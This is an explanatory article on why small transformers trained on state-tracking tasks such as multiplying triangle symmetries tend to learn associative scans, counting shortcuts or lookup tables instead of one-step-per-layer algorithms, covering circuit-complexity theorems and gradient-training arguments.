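# Why transformers rarely learn step-by-step algorithms, and what pushes them toward parallel shortcuts or lookup tables

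## Three ways a transformer can work through a chain of steps

A transformer is a neural network that passes a sequence of symbols through a stack of layers, each of which works on all the symbols at once. Today's large language models are transformers. This design fits some problems badly because their steps depend on one another. For example, the obvious way to find a variable's final value in a program is to apply the first instruction, then apply each later instruction to the previous result. A transformer can do this internally, one step per layer. But when researchers train small transformers on such tasks, the networks usually learn either to combine the steps in parallel, which takes fewer layers, or to store the answers to whole inputs.

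### What one layer can do

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer as a system for translation. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or, in most of the experiments relevant here, single symbols. The network keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for each token's position. It also adds information about the position itself, because otherwise the order of the tokens would make no difference.

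A layer has two parts. Attention gives each position a weighted mixture of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the vectors' contents. In language models, a mask limits each position to information from itself and earlier positions. The feed-forward part, which many papers call the MLP, then transforms each position's vector separately. It uses the same weights at every position, but each layer has its own.

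Both parts add their output to the vector already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at a position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel between layers. What a layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. On their account, attention heads (the units that make up an attention part) serve to move information from one token's residual stream to another's.

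The speed limit comes from the order of these operations. Suppose the second position uses a symbol from the first position to compute a result, and the third position uses that result. In layer 1, attention brings the symbol to the second position, and the feed-forward part computes the result there. The third position can also attend to the second position in layer 1, but attention reads the vectors as the previous layer left them, so it gets only the second position's raw symbol. The result reaches the third position in layer 2. A position can collect information from every earlier position at once, but each piece of information moves between positions only once per layer, so a computation that depends on a result computed at another position has to wait for the next layer.

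In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) consider any task in which each new state is a function of the old state and the next input. A transformer that computes these states in turn must compute each one in a deeper layer than the last, so it eventually runs out of layers. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) uses circuits to make the same point, that a transformer does a vast amount of parallel computation on its tokens but only a limited amount of serial computation.

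In a single pass, a transformer's layers limit how many steps it can do in sequence. Writing out a chain of thought gets around this limit, because a result from the last layer becomes a token that the first layer can read on the next pass. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proved that T written steps let a transformer of fixed depth solve any problem that a circuit of T logic gates can solve.

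### The symmetries of a triangle

A small example makes the alternatives concrete. An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: r0 leaves it alone, r1 and r2 rotate it by 120 and 240 degrees, and s0, s1 and s2 reflect it across its three axes. Any two of these in succession have the same effect as a single one of the six. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and this one has the name D3. Its whole multiplication table fits in 36 cells, with the left factor choosing the row and the right factor the column:

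| | r0 | r1 | r2 | s0 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **r0** | r0 | r1 | r2 | s0 | s1 | s2 |
| **r1** | r1 | r2 | r0 | s1 | s2 | s0 |
| **r2** | r2 | r0 | r1 | s2 | s0 | s1 |
| **s0** | s0 | s2 | s1 | r0 | r2 | r1 |
| **s1** | s1 | s0 | s2 | r1 | r0 | r2 |
| **s2** | s2 | s1 | s0 | r2 | r1 | r0 |

(Geometers usually read a product from right to left, but the table is enough to follow the rest.) Order matters in D3, since r1·s0 is s1 but s0·r1 is s2. D3 is the smallest group where order matters, and it is the same group as S3, the rearrangements of three objects.

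The group word problem is to compute the product of a sequence of group elements. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, chose it as a model of state tracking in general because many other tasks, such as evaluating logical expressions, reduce to composing rearrangements of five or more objects. D3 is too small for that argument to apply, but its products are easy to work out by hand. One example is ((r0·r1)·s0)·s2, which has one element at each of four positions. The state is the running product after each step.

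The sequential algorithm follows the brackets. In layer 1, the second position fetches r0 from the first and computes r0·r1 = r1. In layer 2, the third position fetches that r1 and computes r1·s0 = s1. In layer 3, the fourth position fetches s1 and computes s1·s2 = r2, which is the answer, so the three products take three layers. s0 and s2 stay in the residual stream until they are used. A network could instead gather all the elements at the last position and update the state there, but if it computes one product at a time, it still uses one layer for each.

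An associative scan regroups the product. Group multiplication is associative, so (a·b)·c always equals a·(b·c), and the elements can be grouped in any way as long as they stay in order. The product can therefore be written as (r0·r1)·(s0·s2). In layer 1, the second position computes r0·r1 = r1 while the fourth computes s0·s2 = r1. In layer 2, the fourth position multiplies these two results to get r1·r1 = r2, so two layers are enough. Both results are r1 by coincidence, and they have different meanings. The one at the second position is a state, whereas the one at the fourth sums up what the last two elements do to anything that comes before them. This method doesn't use the state s1 to reach the answer. In the general rule given by Li and colleagues, each layer doubles the number of elements a position can cover, so after layer *l* each position holds the product of the last 2ˡ elements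 up to and including its own (or of all the elements so far, near the start of the sequence).

With a lookup table, the network retrieves a stored answer instead of multiplying the elements. Attention collects all four elements at the last position, and the feed-forward part returns r2, the answer stored for r0, r1, s0, s2. One layer can do this if it is wide enough. There are 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations, and the network must store each answer separately, so storing r2 for this input doesn't help with the input that ends in s1 instead of s2.

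### How the costs grow

| Elements in the chain | Layers, sequential algorithm | Layers, associative scan | Answers in a full lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1,296 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 46,656 |
| 10 | 9 | 4 | 60,466,176 |

For six elements, the sequential algorithm and the scan both need only the 36-entry multiplication table, which they reuse at each step, while the lookup table needs 46,656 answers. But each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the network has to hold a copy of the multiplication table in every layer that multiplies. The sequential algorithm therefore needs five copies (180 entries) and the scan needs three (108 entries). Both store far fewer entries than the lookup table, and the scan uses fewer entries and fewer layers than the sequential algorithm.

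Chain length also determines whether a network can memorise the task. A training run can show a network all 46,656 sequences of six elements, possibly many times. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, trained on sequences of 100 inputs and showed each network at most a million of them, a tiny fraction of those possible, so a network could succeed only by finding some structure in the task. In an experiment on short chains, a network could reach high accuracy by memorising alone.

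There are also intermediate cases between the three methods. A network can merge a couple of steps in each layer and still be recognisably sequential, but it becomes a lookup table if it merges all of them. For example, a layer could combine the current state with the next two elements, using a table of 6³ = 216 entries. The network would then get through six elements in three layers instead of the five that the strictly sequential version needs. Liu and colleagues consider the general case, in which each of √T layers handles √T steps of a chain of length T. They note that the required width grows exponentially in √T if the network doesn't exploit any structure in the task.

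D3 also has correct methods that are shallower than the scan. For instance, attention can count the reflections in the input in one layer, and that count determines whether the answer is a rotation or a reflection. Liu and colleagues call any solution a "shortcut" if its depth grows more slowly than the length of the input, and the term does not imply that its answers are wrong.

### Looped and untied models

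The copies of the multiplication table would disappear if all the layers shared their weights. A looped transformer shares weights by applying one block of layers several times, feeding the block's output back in as input. This sharing is called weight tying, and a standard transformer, in which every layer has its own weights, is called untied. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compares the two at equal effective depth, which is the number of layer evaluations in one pass, counting repeats. A block of four layers applied eight times has an effective depth of 32, the same as an untied stack of 32 layers. In the paper's experiments, the looped version has 3.22 million parameters and the untied one has 25.72 million.

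For the sequential algorithm, the difference affects more than storage. An untied network has to learn the multiplication rule separately in every layer that uses it, and nothing forces the copies to agree or to emerge at the same time in training. A looped network learns the rule once and can apply it to the next element on each pass. Looping does not remove the limit on depth. Mozer and colleagues point out that the states in a looped transformer still move upward with each layer evaluation, and the number of repetitions limits how far they can go.

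Training involves random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples, so two networks with the same design and data can turn out differently. A number called the seed fixes these choices for each run. Sesodia and colleagues train five seeds of each main configuration and count how many solve the task. Liu and colleagues generally report the best of 20 runs, because they wanted to know whether training can find a good solution at all. Reporting the best run can make a method that works once in 20 attempts look excellent, while counting successes would show that it rarely works.

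### What the training scores

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from given targets. For the triangle task, the experimenter can choose which targets to use. Suppose the input is r0, r1, s0, s2, followed by a marker that prompts the network to answer.

An answer-only loss compares only the output at the marker with the correct answer r2. The outputs at earlier positions have no target, so the network can use those positions for any computation.

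The standard objective for language models is an every-token loss, which scores the prediction of each next token. After r0 the target is r1, after r1 it is s0, and so on. If the experimenter drew the elements at random, a network can do no better than give each of the six a probability of one in six. Only the last prediction requires multiplication. Sesodia and colleagues train with this kind of loss on a related task, in which the network follows a chain of links from node to node and no target names an intermediate node on the route.

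State supervision trains the network to output the running product at each position: r0 at the first, then r1, s1 and r2. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both train this way, as do Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*. Their 2026 paper's reasons are that it blocks solutions that produce only the final answer and supplies a correct value for every intermediate result.

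State supervision specifies what the network must output at each position after the last layer, but not how the network computes the state or in which layer the state first appears. The associative scan also produces every running product. At the third position, it computes r1·s0 in layer 1 and multiplies by r0 in layer 2. A network can therefore score perfectly under state supervision without ever running the sequential algorithm. To constrain when the state appears, an experimenter has to add something, such as targets for intermediate layers.

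### Why anyone wants the slower method

There are reasons to want the sequential algorithm, but getting correct answers isn't much of one. It uses the most layers, and Liu and colleagues are right to call shortcuts perfectly valid ways of doing the computation.

The intermediate values of a step-by-step algorithm are the states after each step. The experimenter knows these states in advance and can train a linear probe (a simple classifier that takes the network's internal vectors as input) to find where in the network each one becomes readable. If successive states become readable at successive layers, a plot of the results looks like a staircase. Sesodia and colleagues note that ordinary text has no such known intermediate states to check against. A scan also has intermediate values, but they are products of stretches of the input, and a pure lookup table has none.

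A network that has learned the rule for one step might handle longer inputs than it saw in training, because the rule is the same however long the chain is. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of ordinary transformers fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training, while recurrent networks, which update a state once per token, remained perfectly accurate, as did transformers that wrote out each state as a token. This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because neither of the successful systems did one step per layer inside a single pass. An untied transformer with eight layers that computes one product in each can combine at most nine elements, however well it has learned the rule. A looped transformer can repeat its block to handle more, provided that the block still works beyond the number of repetitions it was trained on.

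Researchers also need networks that certainly compute sequentially, so they can test tools for detecting sequential computation. Zhang and colleagues wanted one to test their measure of how many loops a network needs before its outputs settle. They revealed the input tokens one loop at a time, which forced the network to work serially. A network that learned the sequential algorithm with the whole input in view would be a more natural test case, if researchers could get one.

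How many dependent steps a transformer actually takes in a single pass, rather than how many its depth would allow, also matters for oversight, because it affects how much reasoning the model could do without writing any of it down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* suggests that written reasoning should be more transparent when a model can do less serial computation between one token and the next.

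It is easy to show that a transformer with enough layers can implement the sequential algorithm, but that doesn't make it likely to learn it. A transformer can also implement the scan and, given enough width, the lookup table. Liu and colleagues note that their constructions establish only that certain solutions exist among the possible settings of the weights. All three methods can reach perfect accuracy on the triangle task, and when they do, a loss that depends only on the network's final outputs gives training no reason to find one rather than another.

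## What theory says about parallel solutions

Multiplying the symmetries of a triangle, updating a variable in a program and moving a piece along a board all involve a state that each input changes according to a fixed rule. Liu and colleagues proved four theorems about how many layers a transformer needs for such tasks. The number of layers is usually far smaller than the number of steps, even for tasks that seem to require working through the steps in order.

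### State machines and shortcuts

A semiautomaton consists of a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for each combination of state and input:

qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ)

Here σₜ is the input at step t and qₜ is the state after it. A full automaton also has a rule that turns states into outputs. In the triangle task, Q and Σ both consist of the six elements of D3, and δ is the multiplication table. A network simulates a semiautomaton at length T if it gives the correct state after every step, for every sequence of T inputs.

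Liu and colleagues formally define a shortcut as a series of networks, one for each length T, that all simulate the semiautomaton and whose depth is o(T), meaning that depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows. Networks with √T layers therefore qualify, but networks that merge two steps in every layer don't, because they have about T/2 layers and the ratio stays near one half. Because the definition describes how depth grows with T, it doesn't strictly apply to a single trained network that handles a single length.

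The definition also includes lookup tables, as Liu and colleagues note. A lookup table has constant depth but must store |Σ|ᵀ answers, where |Σ| is the number of possible input symbols. To exclude such cases, they look for shortcuts of polynomial width, meaning the width grows no faster than some fixed power of T, |Q| and |Σ|.

### Logarithmic depth for every semiautomaton

The associative scan on D3 multiplied neighbouring inputs. In many semiautomata, the inputs don't form a group and some destroy information, so it is less obvious what a network could combine. Liu and colleagues solve this by treating each input as a function from states to states.

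Suppose a piece sits on a row of three squares. L moves it one square left and R one square right, and a move off the end does nothing. We can write L as the list [1, 1, 2], which gives the piece's new square if it was on square 1, 2 or 3. R is [2, 3, 3]. Doing L and then R gives [2, 2, 3], and doing R and then L gives [1, 2, 2]. For the input L, R, R, L, a transformer can compute these two lists in layer 1 and compose them in layer 2, without working out where the piece is after each move. The result is [2, 2, 2], so the piece ends on square 2 wherever it started.

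Composition of functions is always associative, so the method works for every semiautomaton. It takes log₂ T layers, rounded up. In layer *l*, one attention head reads the list at its own position and another reads the list 2ˡ⁻¹ positions back. The feed-forward part then composes the two. Composing two lists only means looking up the entries of one in the other, so the network doesn't need to store all 729 possible pairs of lists for three squares. This takes a width proportional to |Q|².

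This construction is small for D3 but very large for a task with many states. A program with 20 true-or-false variables has about a million states, so the construction would need on the order of a trillion feed-forward units, even if each instruction changes only one variable and is easy to carry out. The theorem covers every finite-state task, but this kind of scan is practical only when the number of states is small.

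A network could also merge k functions at a time instead of two, which reduces the number of layers to log T divided by log k. Liu and colleagues point out that the width then grows exponentially in k.

### Parity as a count

Some tasks need even less depth because an attention head can average over all the positions it can attend to, as well as fetch a single item. It averages by weighting those positions equally.

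The standard example is parity. The state is 0 or 1, and an input of 1 flips it while an input of 0 leaves it alone. Starting from 0, the inputs 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 give the states 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. These can be computed by updating the state one input at a time, but each state also equals the number of 1s so far, mod 2 (the remainder on division by 2). Here the counts are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, and their remainders match the states. One layer is therefore enough for any length, with attention computing the count and the feed-forward part computing the remainder.

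Attention produces an average, so the third position would get 2/3 when the count is 2. In the construction by Liu and colleagues, an extra token at the start takes just enough attention that every input has the weight 1/(2T) at every position, which makes the output proportional to the count. The feed-forward part then stores the remainder for each possible count. This is also a lookup table, but it lists counts instead of whole sequences, so 100 inputs need 101 entries rather than 2¹⁰⁰. It fails on any count it doesn't cover, which is one reason trained networks can go wrong on unusual inputs. Feed-forward units with a periodic response, such as a sine wave, would make the table unnecessary.

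### The triangle in two stages

Counting this way works for any group in which order doesn't matter. Order does matter in D3, so one round of counting isn't enough, but two rounds are.

Every element of D3 can be written as rᵃsᵇ, where r is the rotation r1, s is the reflection s0, a is 0, 1 or 2, and b is 0 or 1. For example, s2 is r²s. Moving a reflection right past a rotation reverses the rotation, so s·r equals r²·s, where r² is the inverse of r. Moving all the reflections in a long product to the right end therefore reverses each rotation once for every reflection originally to its left.

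Let Bᵢ₋₁ be the number of reflections before position i. The product of n elements is then rᴬsᴮ, where B is the total number of reflections mod 2 and

A = (−1)^(B₀)·a₁ + (−1)^(B₁)·a₂ + … + (−1)^(Bₙ₋₁)·aₙ mod 3

So stage one counts the earlier reflections at every position. Stage two adds up the rotations, with a minus sign wherever that count is odd. For ((r0·r1)·s0)·s2 the calculation is as follows:

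| | r0 | r1 | s0 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation part aᵢ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Reflection part bᵢ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier reflections Bᵢ₋₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Signed rotation | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 |
| Running total mod 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Running product | r0 | r1 | s1 | r2 |

The total is 0 + 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, which is 2 mod 3, and the number of reflections is even, so the answer is r2. Liu and colleagues explain the same idea with a car on a circular road. At each step, the car either drives to the next station or makes a U-turn. Counting the U-turns so far gives the car's direction, and adding up the drives, with signs set by the direction of each, gives its position.

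Two layers can do this for a sequence of any length. In layer 1, attention counts the reflections and the feed-forward part attaches the sign to the position's own rotation. In layer 2, attention adds the signed rotations and the feed-forward part takes the remainder. The general construction in the paper by Liu and colleagues takes four layers because it multiplies in the opposite order and uses separate layers for the sign changes. The scan needs three layers for five elements and seven for a hundred.

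The bottom row of the table contains the correct running product at every position, so the two-stage method also satisfies state supervision. Choosing D3 because order matters in it rules out a simple count, but not every solution shallower than the scan.

### Which tasks split into counters

The two stages work because D3 decomposes into a counter mod 2 for the reflections and a counter mod 3 for the rotations. A group is solvable if repeating this kind of decomposition eventually leaves only counters. (In algebraic terms, it has a chain of subgroups, each normal in the next, in which every successive quotient is commutative.) S4, the group of 24 rearrangements of four objects, is solvable, but S5, the group of 120 rearrangements of five, isn't, because it contains A5, the smallest non-solvable group. A5 consists of the 60 rearrangements that one can make with an even number of swaps. It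 isn't commutative and can't be decomposed further.

Semiautomata that aren't groups also need a memory unit, because some of their inputs overwrite the state. The unit returns the last value written to it. A single attention head can implement it by scoring later positions higher and penalising positions that write nothing, so that nearly all its weight falls on the most recent write.

Krohn and Rhodes published a proof in 1965 that every finite semiautomaton can be broken down into a cascade of simpler machines, each of which can read the original input and the states of the machines before it. If all the groups involved are solvable, counters and memory units are enough to build the cascade. Liu and colleagues show that one layer can simulate either kind of component and that the length of the cascade depends only on the number of states. Every solvable semiautomaton therefore has a shortcut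 whose depth doesn't grow with T.

The constants can be large, though. The depth bound grows roughly as |Q|² log |Q|, and the width bound contains a term that is doubly exponential in |Q|. For solvable groups, Liu and colleagues give a better depth bound of 3 log₂ of the number of group elements. This guarantees a 13-layer solution for S4, but a 13-layer scan can handle sequences of up to 8,192 elements. Going by these bounds alone, the constant-depth solution for S4 needs fewer layers than a scan only on sequences longer than that, although the direct construction for D3 does so from five elements.

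### Gridworlds in two layers

The Krohn-Rhodes method does not always give the shallowest solution. For the row of squares, for example, which researchers call a one-dimensional gridworld, Liu and colleagues found a solution with a depth of two, regardless of the input length or the number of squares.

Without walls, the piece's position would be the number of right moves minus the number of left moves. The same count works with walls if it starts from the last time the piece was at one, so the model only has to find when that was and which wall it was. Layer 1 computes running totals as though there were no walls, and layer 2 uses them to find the last wall.

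Suppose the piece starts on square 1 of three and the input is R, R, R, L. The running totals are 1, 2, 3, 2. The network scans back from the end until it has found as many different totals as there are squares, which here means scanning the whole sequence. The highest total, 3, came after the lowest, 1, so the piece was at the right-hand wall when the total was 3. The total has since fallen by one, so the piece is now on square 2. Moving the piece step by step through squares 2, 3, 3 and 2 gives the same answer.

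The two-layer result assumes that the feed-forward part can take the maximum of many numbers in one operation, which standard transformers can't do. Without that operation, the feed-forward part needs either a width exponential in the number of squares or extra depth. Even so, gridworlds show that a task can have a parallel solution that isn't obvious. The effect of a move depends on where the piece is, so step-by-step tracking looks unavoidable, and Liu and colleagues worked out their algorithm only after seeing attention patterns in a trained transformer that picked out the walls.

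### Where constant depth runs out

Liu and colleagues' fourth theorem sets a limit on transformers with fixed depth, width polynomial in T and numbers stored with about log T bits. Such transformers cannot simulate a non-solvable semiautomaton on sufficiently long inputs unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are equal.

Both classes consist of problems that circuits of logic gates can solve when the number of gates is polynomial in the input length. In NC1, each gate reads only a few wires, and the circuit's depth can grow with the logarithm of the input length. In TC0, the depth is fixed for all input lengths, but a gate can read any number of wires and, for instance, compute whether most of them are on. NC1 contains all of TC0 because a shallow tree of small gates can do the same counting as one large gate. NC1 is usually conjectured to be strictly larger, but nobody has proved it.

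A fixed-depth transformer belongs with TC0 because attention, like a majority gate, adds up information from the whole input in one operation. Non-solvable groups belong with NC1 because Barrington proved in 1986 that any NC1 circuit can be turned into a long product of rearrangements. The identity stands for "false" and some other rearrangement for "true". The product p·q·p⁻¹·q⁻¹ is the identity whenever p or q is, and in S5 one can choose p and q so that it is not the identity when both are "true". This product therefore acts as an AND gate, and nesting such products reproduces the circuit. The construction fails in D3 because p·q·p⁻¹·q⁻¹ is always a rotation there, and rotations commute with one another, so nesting the pattern a second time always gives the identity.

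A task can have few states and still lack a constant-depth solution. Following a ball under four cups while someone rearranges them is a solvable task, because the rearrangements form the solvable group S4. With five cups there are only five states, but the rearrangements can generate all of S5, which is not solvable, so the negative theorem rules out a constant-depth solution. The scan still works, so even a non-solvable group doesn't force a transformer to compute one state after another.

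### The price of parallelism

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any fixed-depth transformer that stores its numbers with logarithmically many bits. Such a transformer can therefore compute only what these circuits can, whatever the task. They trace this limit to the architecture's parallelism, which also makes transformers useful by letting training scale up. They argue that any equally parallel architecture will probably have similar limits. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024), Sanford and colleagues likewise identify parallelism as a key difference between transformers and recurrent networks, which process their inputs serially.

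Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, studied transformers whose depth grows slightly with input length. They object that the logarithmic-depth construction by Liu and colleagues needs new weights for every input length, leaves out residual connections and assumes special positional encodings. Their own construction avoids these problems, using a looped transformer with one fixed set of weights. It can recognise any regular language (a set of strings that a finite automaton can pick out) at any length n by repeating a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and then applying nine more layers. The network uses much of the extra depth to work out by integer division which positions to combine on each pass, and to erase old values from the residual stream before they interfere with new ones.

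If the layers don't share weights, 4 log₂ n + 5 layers are enough, again with the logarithm rounded up. A network with 32 layers can therefore handle strings of up to 64 symbols. (The paper's introduction gives 107, which ignores the rounding.)

| Layers needed | 6 elements | 64 elements | 1,024 elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential algorithm, one product per layer | 5 | 63 | 1,023 |
| Composing functions, Liu and colleagues | 3 | 6 | 10 |
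| Two-stage method, D3 only | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Untied, Merrill and Sabharwal | 17 | 29 | 45 |
| Looped, Merrill and Sabharwal | 33 | 57 | 89 |

The comparison is rough because the last two rows allow for details of real transformers that the first three leave out. Still, it shows that a theorem about how depth grows with chain length is of little use for a chain of six steps. At that length, the constructions by Merrill and Sabharwal are much deeper than the idealised sequential algorithm, and they become shallower than it only on longer chains.

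The doubling trick also works for following links in a network. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer of logarithmic depth can decide whether a path connects two points. A path of at most eight links connects them if some midpoint lies within four links of both, and the transformer can find the four-link paths from two-link paths in the same way. For 128 points this takes 32 layers, but it needs more than two million blank tokens as working space, one for each combination of start, midpoint and end.

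Adding width to a transformer helps much less than adding depth. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer of fixed depth stays within TC0 even if its width grows polynomially with the input, or if it writes out a logarithmic number of reasoning steps. They also trained ordinary untied transformers to output the running products of A5 elements, and recorded the longest stretch on which the best run at each size was at least 95 per cent accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, whereas doubling the width added only about seven elements. Their fitted line implies that 24 layers can handle roughly 300 elements. A network that computed one product per layer could handle only 25, so the successful runs must have used some parallel method, although accuracy alone doesn't identify which.

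Some problems do seem to resist parallel solutions, such as evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit given as part of the input. Merrill and Sabharwal note that transformers of logarithmic depth can't solve this problem unless every problem solvable in polynomial time also has a fast parallel solution, which few researchers expect. The amount of information to track grows with the input, so this isn't a finite-state task and the theorem about logarithmic depth doesn't cover it.

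### What existence leaves open

A parallel solution can exist and still be hard to find, and how hard a task is to learn need not match the complexity of the circuit it requires. Breaking a semiautomaton down into counters and memory units involves a search, and Liu and colleagues point out that related problems are computationally very hard in the worst case, yet gradient training often succeeds on the same tasks. Conversely, one layer is enough for parity in theory, but they found that one-layer networks often learned it poorly and that deeper ones did better.

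The theorems imply that a transformer with too few layers cannot run the sequential algorithm unless it is wide enough to merge several steps into each layer. Adding layers makes the sequential algorithm possible, but an experimenter cannot rule out a shortcut this way, because the transformer can run the shortcut in some layers and let the residual stream carry the answer unchanged through the rest.

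## Why gradient training may find parallel solutions and memorisation first

All three methods can reach perfect accuracy, so if training favours one of them, the reason must lie in how training finds it. Training usually uses gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change to each weight would affect the loss, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Gradient descent can build up a solution gradually only if half-finished versions of that solution already lower the loss. Several arguments suggest that half-finished versions of the sequential algorithm barely lower it, but most of them apply to the associative scan too.

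### A weak signal through a chain of products

Suppose a half-trained network computes each of k products in D3 correctly with probability p, and otherwise returns one of the six elements at random. If every product is correct, so is the answer. If even one is random, the answer is random too, because a uniformly random element stays uniformly random when the network multiplies it by something else. The accuracy is therefore

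pᵏ + (1 − pᵏ)/6 = 1/6 + (5/6)pᵏ

With p = 0.5 and k = 6 (a chain of seven elements), this gives 18.0 per cent, against 16.7 per cent for guessing. The loss changes even less. It is usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct answer. Guessing gives a loss of 1.7918, and a network whose probabilities match its 18.0 per cent accuracy gets 1.7912.

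Improving one product helps more when the others are already accurate. Raising one product from p = 0.5 to perfect adds 1.3 percentage points if the other five are still at 0.5, but 41.7 points if they are already perfect. Training should therefore show a long plateau and then a sudden rise. This is only an illustration, because a real network passes on graded vectors instead of results that are either right or wrong, and its errors may not be independent.

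Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, found such a plateau on a harder version of parity, in which only some of the input bits count and the network must learn which. They applied a one-layer transformer repeatedly to its own output and gave it 64 bits, 32 of which counted. When they scored only the final answer, the network learned nothing, and a multilayer transformer did no better. When they supplied and scored the correct value at every intermediate stage, the network solved the task. When they scored the intermediate values but made the network use its own earlier outputs, its errors on those values fell, but its final answer never got better than chance. Kim and Suzuki explain that the last stage can't produce anything informative until the network has solved all the earlier ones.

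The intermediate values in that experiment form pairs and then pairs of pairs, as in an associative scan. A weak training signal is a problem for any solution that multiplies many uncertain results together, in any order.

Memorisation avoids the problem because each stored answer raises accuracy by the same small amount, regardless of what else the network has learned. A network that has stored the answers to half of its training sequences and guesses the rest is right on 58.3 per cent overall. Short training examples also avoid the problem, because a two-element example depends on a single product. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer transformers on tasks such as parity, using sequences of 1 to 32 inputs, and accuracy rose first on the short sequences. However, their networks wrote out every state as a token, so even the long sequences provided training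 targets for single steps.

### Copies of the multiplication table

A transformer whose layers don't share weights has to learn five copies of the multiplication table to run the sequential algorithm on six elements, but only three to run a scan. Each copy must also read its input in whatever form the previous layer wrote it.

Improving layer 1's copy of the table also helps the scan more than it helps the untied sequential algorithm. The answer depends on five products under either method. In the scan, layer 1 supplies three of them (elements 1 and 2, 3 and 4, and 5 and 6), and layers 2 and 3 supply one each. In the untied sequential algorithm, each copy supplies only one. The table below shows the accuracy if every product starts at p = 0.5 and training perfects one copy at a time, beginning with layer 1.

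| Copies perfected | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, untied | 19.3% | 21.9% | 27.1% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 100% |
| Scan, untied | 19.3% | 37.5% | 58.3% | 100% | | |
| Sequential, looped | 19.3% | 100% | | | | |

The untied sequential network starts with the flattest part of the curve. The first copy gains it 2.6 points, against 18.2 for the scan.

A network must also learn where each layer should attend. In a scan, attention reaches one position back in layer 1, two in layer 2 and four in layer 3. The sequential algorithm can use the same move every time. Each position takes the value from one position back and multiplies it by its own original element, while the first position keeps its value. After one pass, a position holds the product of the last two elements, after two passes the last three, and so on. A looped network can therefore learn one move and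 one table and repeat them. To run a scan, it would have to double the distance on each pass with the same weights, which is why the looped construction by Merrill and Sabharwal needs so much arithmetic on positions. The comparison is less clear in an untied network, since the scan needs three different distances while the sequential algorithm needs five layers to learn the same distance separately.

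These arguments are about how much a network has to learn, and nobody has proved that this amount affects which solution gradient descent finds. If they are right, weight tying should help networks learn the sequential algorithm, which can be tested. *Training a transformer to compose one step per layer*, a 2026 post by Brendan Long, reports early support for this prediction.

When a transformer writes out its steps, one circuit can serve every step because the network runs again for each token. Cabannes and colleagues found that their two-layer networks learned such a circuit. Its attention fetched the previous state and the next input, and in the simplest case its second feed-forward part computed the new state. After training a network to copy its input, they retrained only that feed-forward part on parity, and the network reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data.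 Gradient descent can evidently find a reusable step when the set-up allows reuse, although here the reuse was across tokens, not layers.

### What the learning proofs cover

Several theorems show that transformers cannot efficiently learn some functions they can represent. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, study the same version of parity, in which only k of the n input bits count. They prove that one layer can represent the function. But without intermediate steps in the data, the number of examples needed to do better than chance grows exponentially with k. If each example includes the steps of computing the parity one bit at a time, a number of examples roughly proportional to n is enough.

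When k is greater than 1, no single bit correlates with the final parity, so at the start of training no position looks more useful than any other. With written steps, the next token depends only on the current one and one further bit. That bit is easier to pick out, and attention can learn to focus on it.

The negative theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, fewer than about nk/log n weights, and a fixed number of passes through the data. The weights then can't hold enough information about past examples to reveal which bits count. Wen and colleagues found that repeating the data helps. With 20 bits, six of which counted, they trained on 10,000 examples, about one per cent of the possible inputs, for 1,000 passes. Almost every combination of one to four layers and one to four heads reached perfect accuracy on held-out inputs. With written steps, training reached the same accuracy in five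 passes.

Kim and Suzuki use an earlier theorem that limits how much the gradient can depend on which bits count. The gradient's variance across all possible targets is at most a bound on its squared size, divided by the number of targets. When 32 of 64 bits count, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ targets, so the gradient is nearly the same for all of them and a little noise hides the difference. The proof lets an adversary choose the noise, which doesn't happen in ordinary training. It also assumes that the learner sees only averaged gradients. Kim and Suzuki note that a learner that could work with the individual examples would need only about as many examples as there are bits, because it could find the target by solving a system of linear equations.

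*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) proves a similar bound for a task that is closer to the group word problem, because the learner has to compose functions k times. It shows that learners that see only approximate averages over the data need an amount of computation or a number of examples that is exponential in k. The paper treats such learners as a good proxy for gradient descent, but it doesn't prove the bound for gradient descent itself.

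The bounds on hidden parities depend on a very large number of possible targets. In the triangle task, every element in the chain affects the answer, and shuffling the names of the group's six elements gives only 120 different multiplication tables, however long the chain is. The gradient signal may still be weak, but the counting argument doesn't prove that learning D3 is hard.

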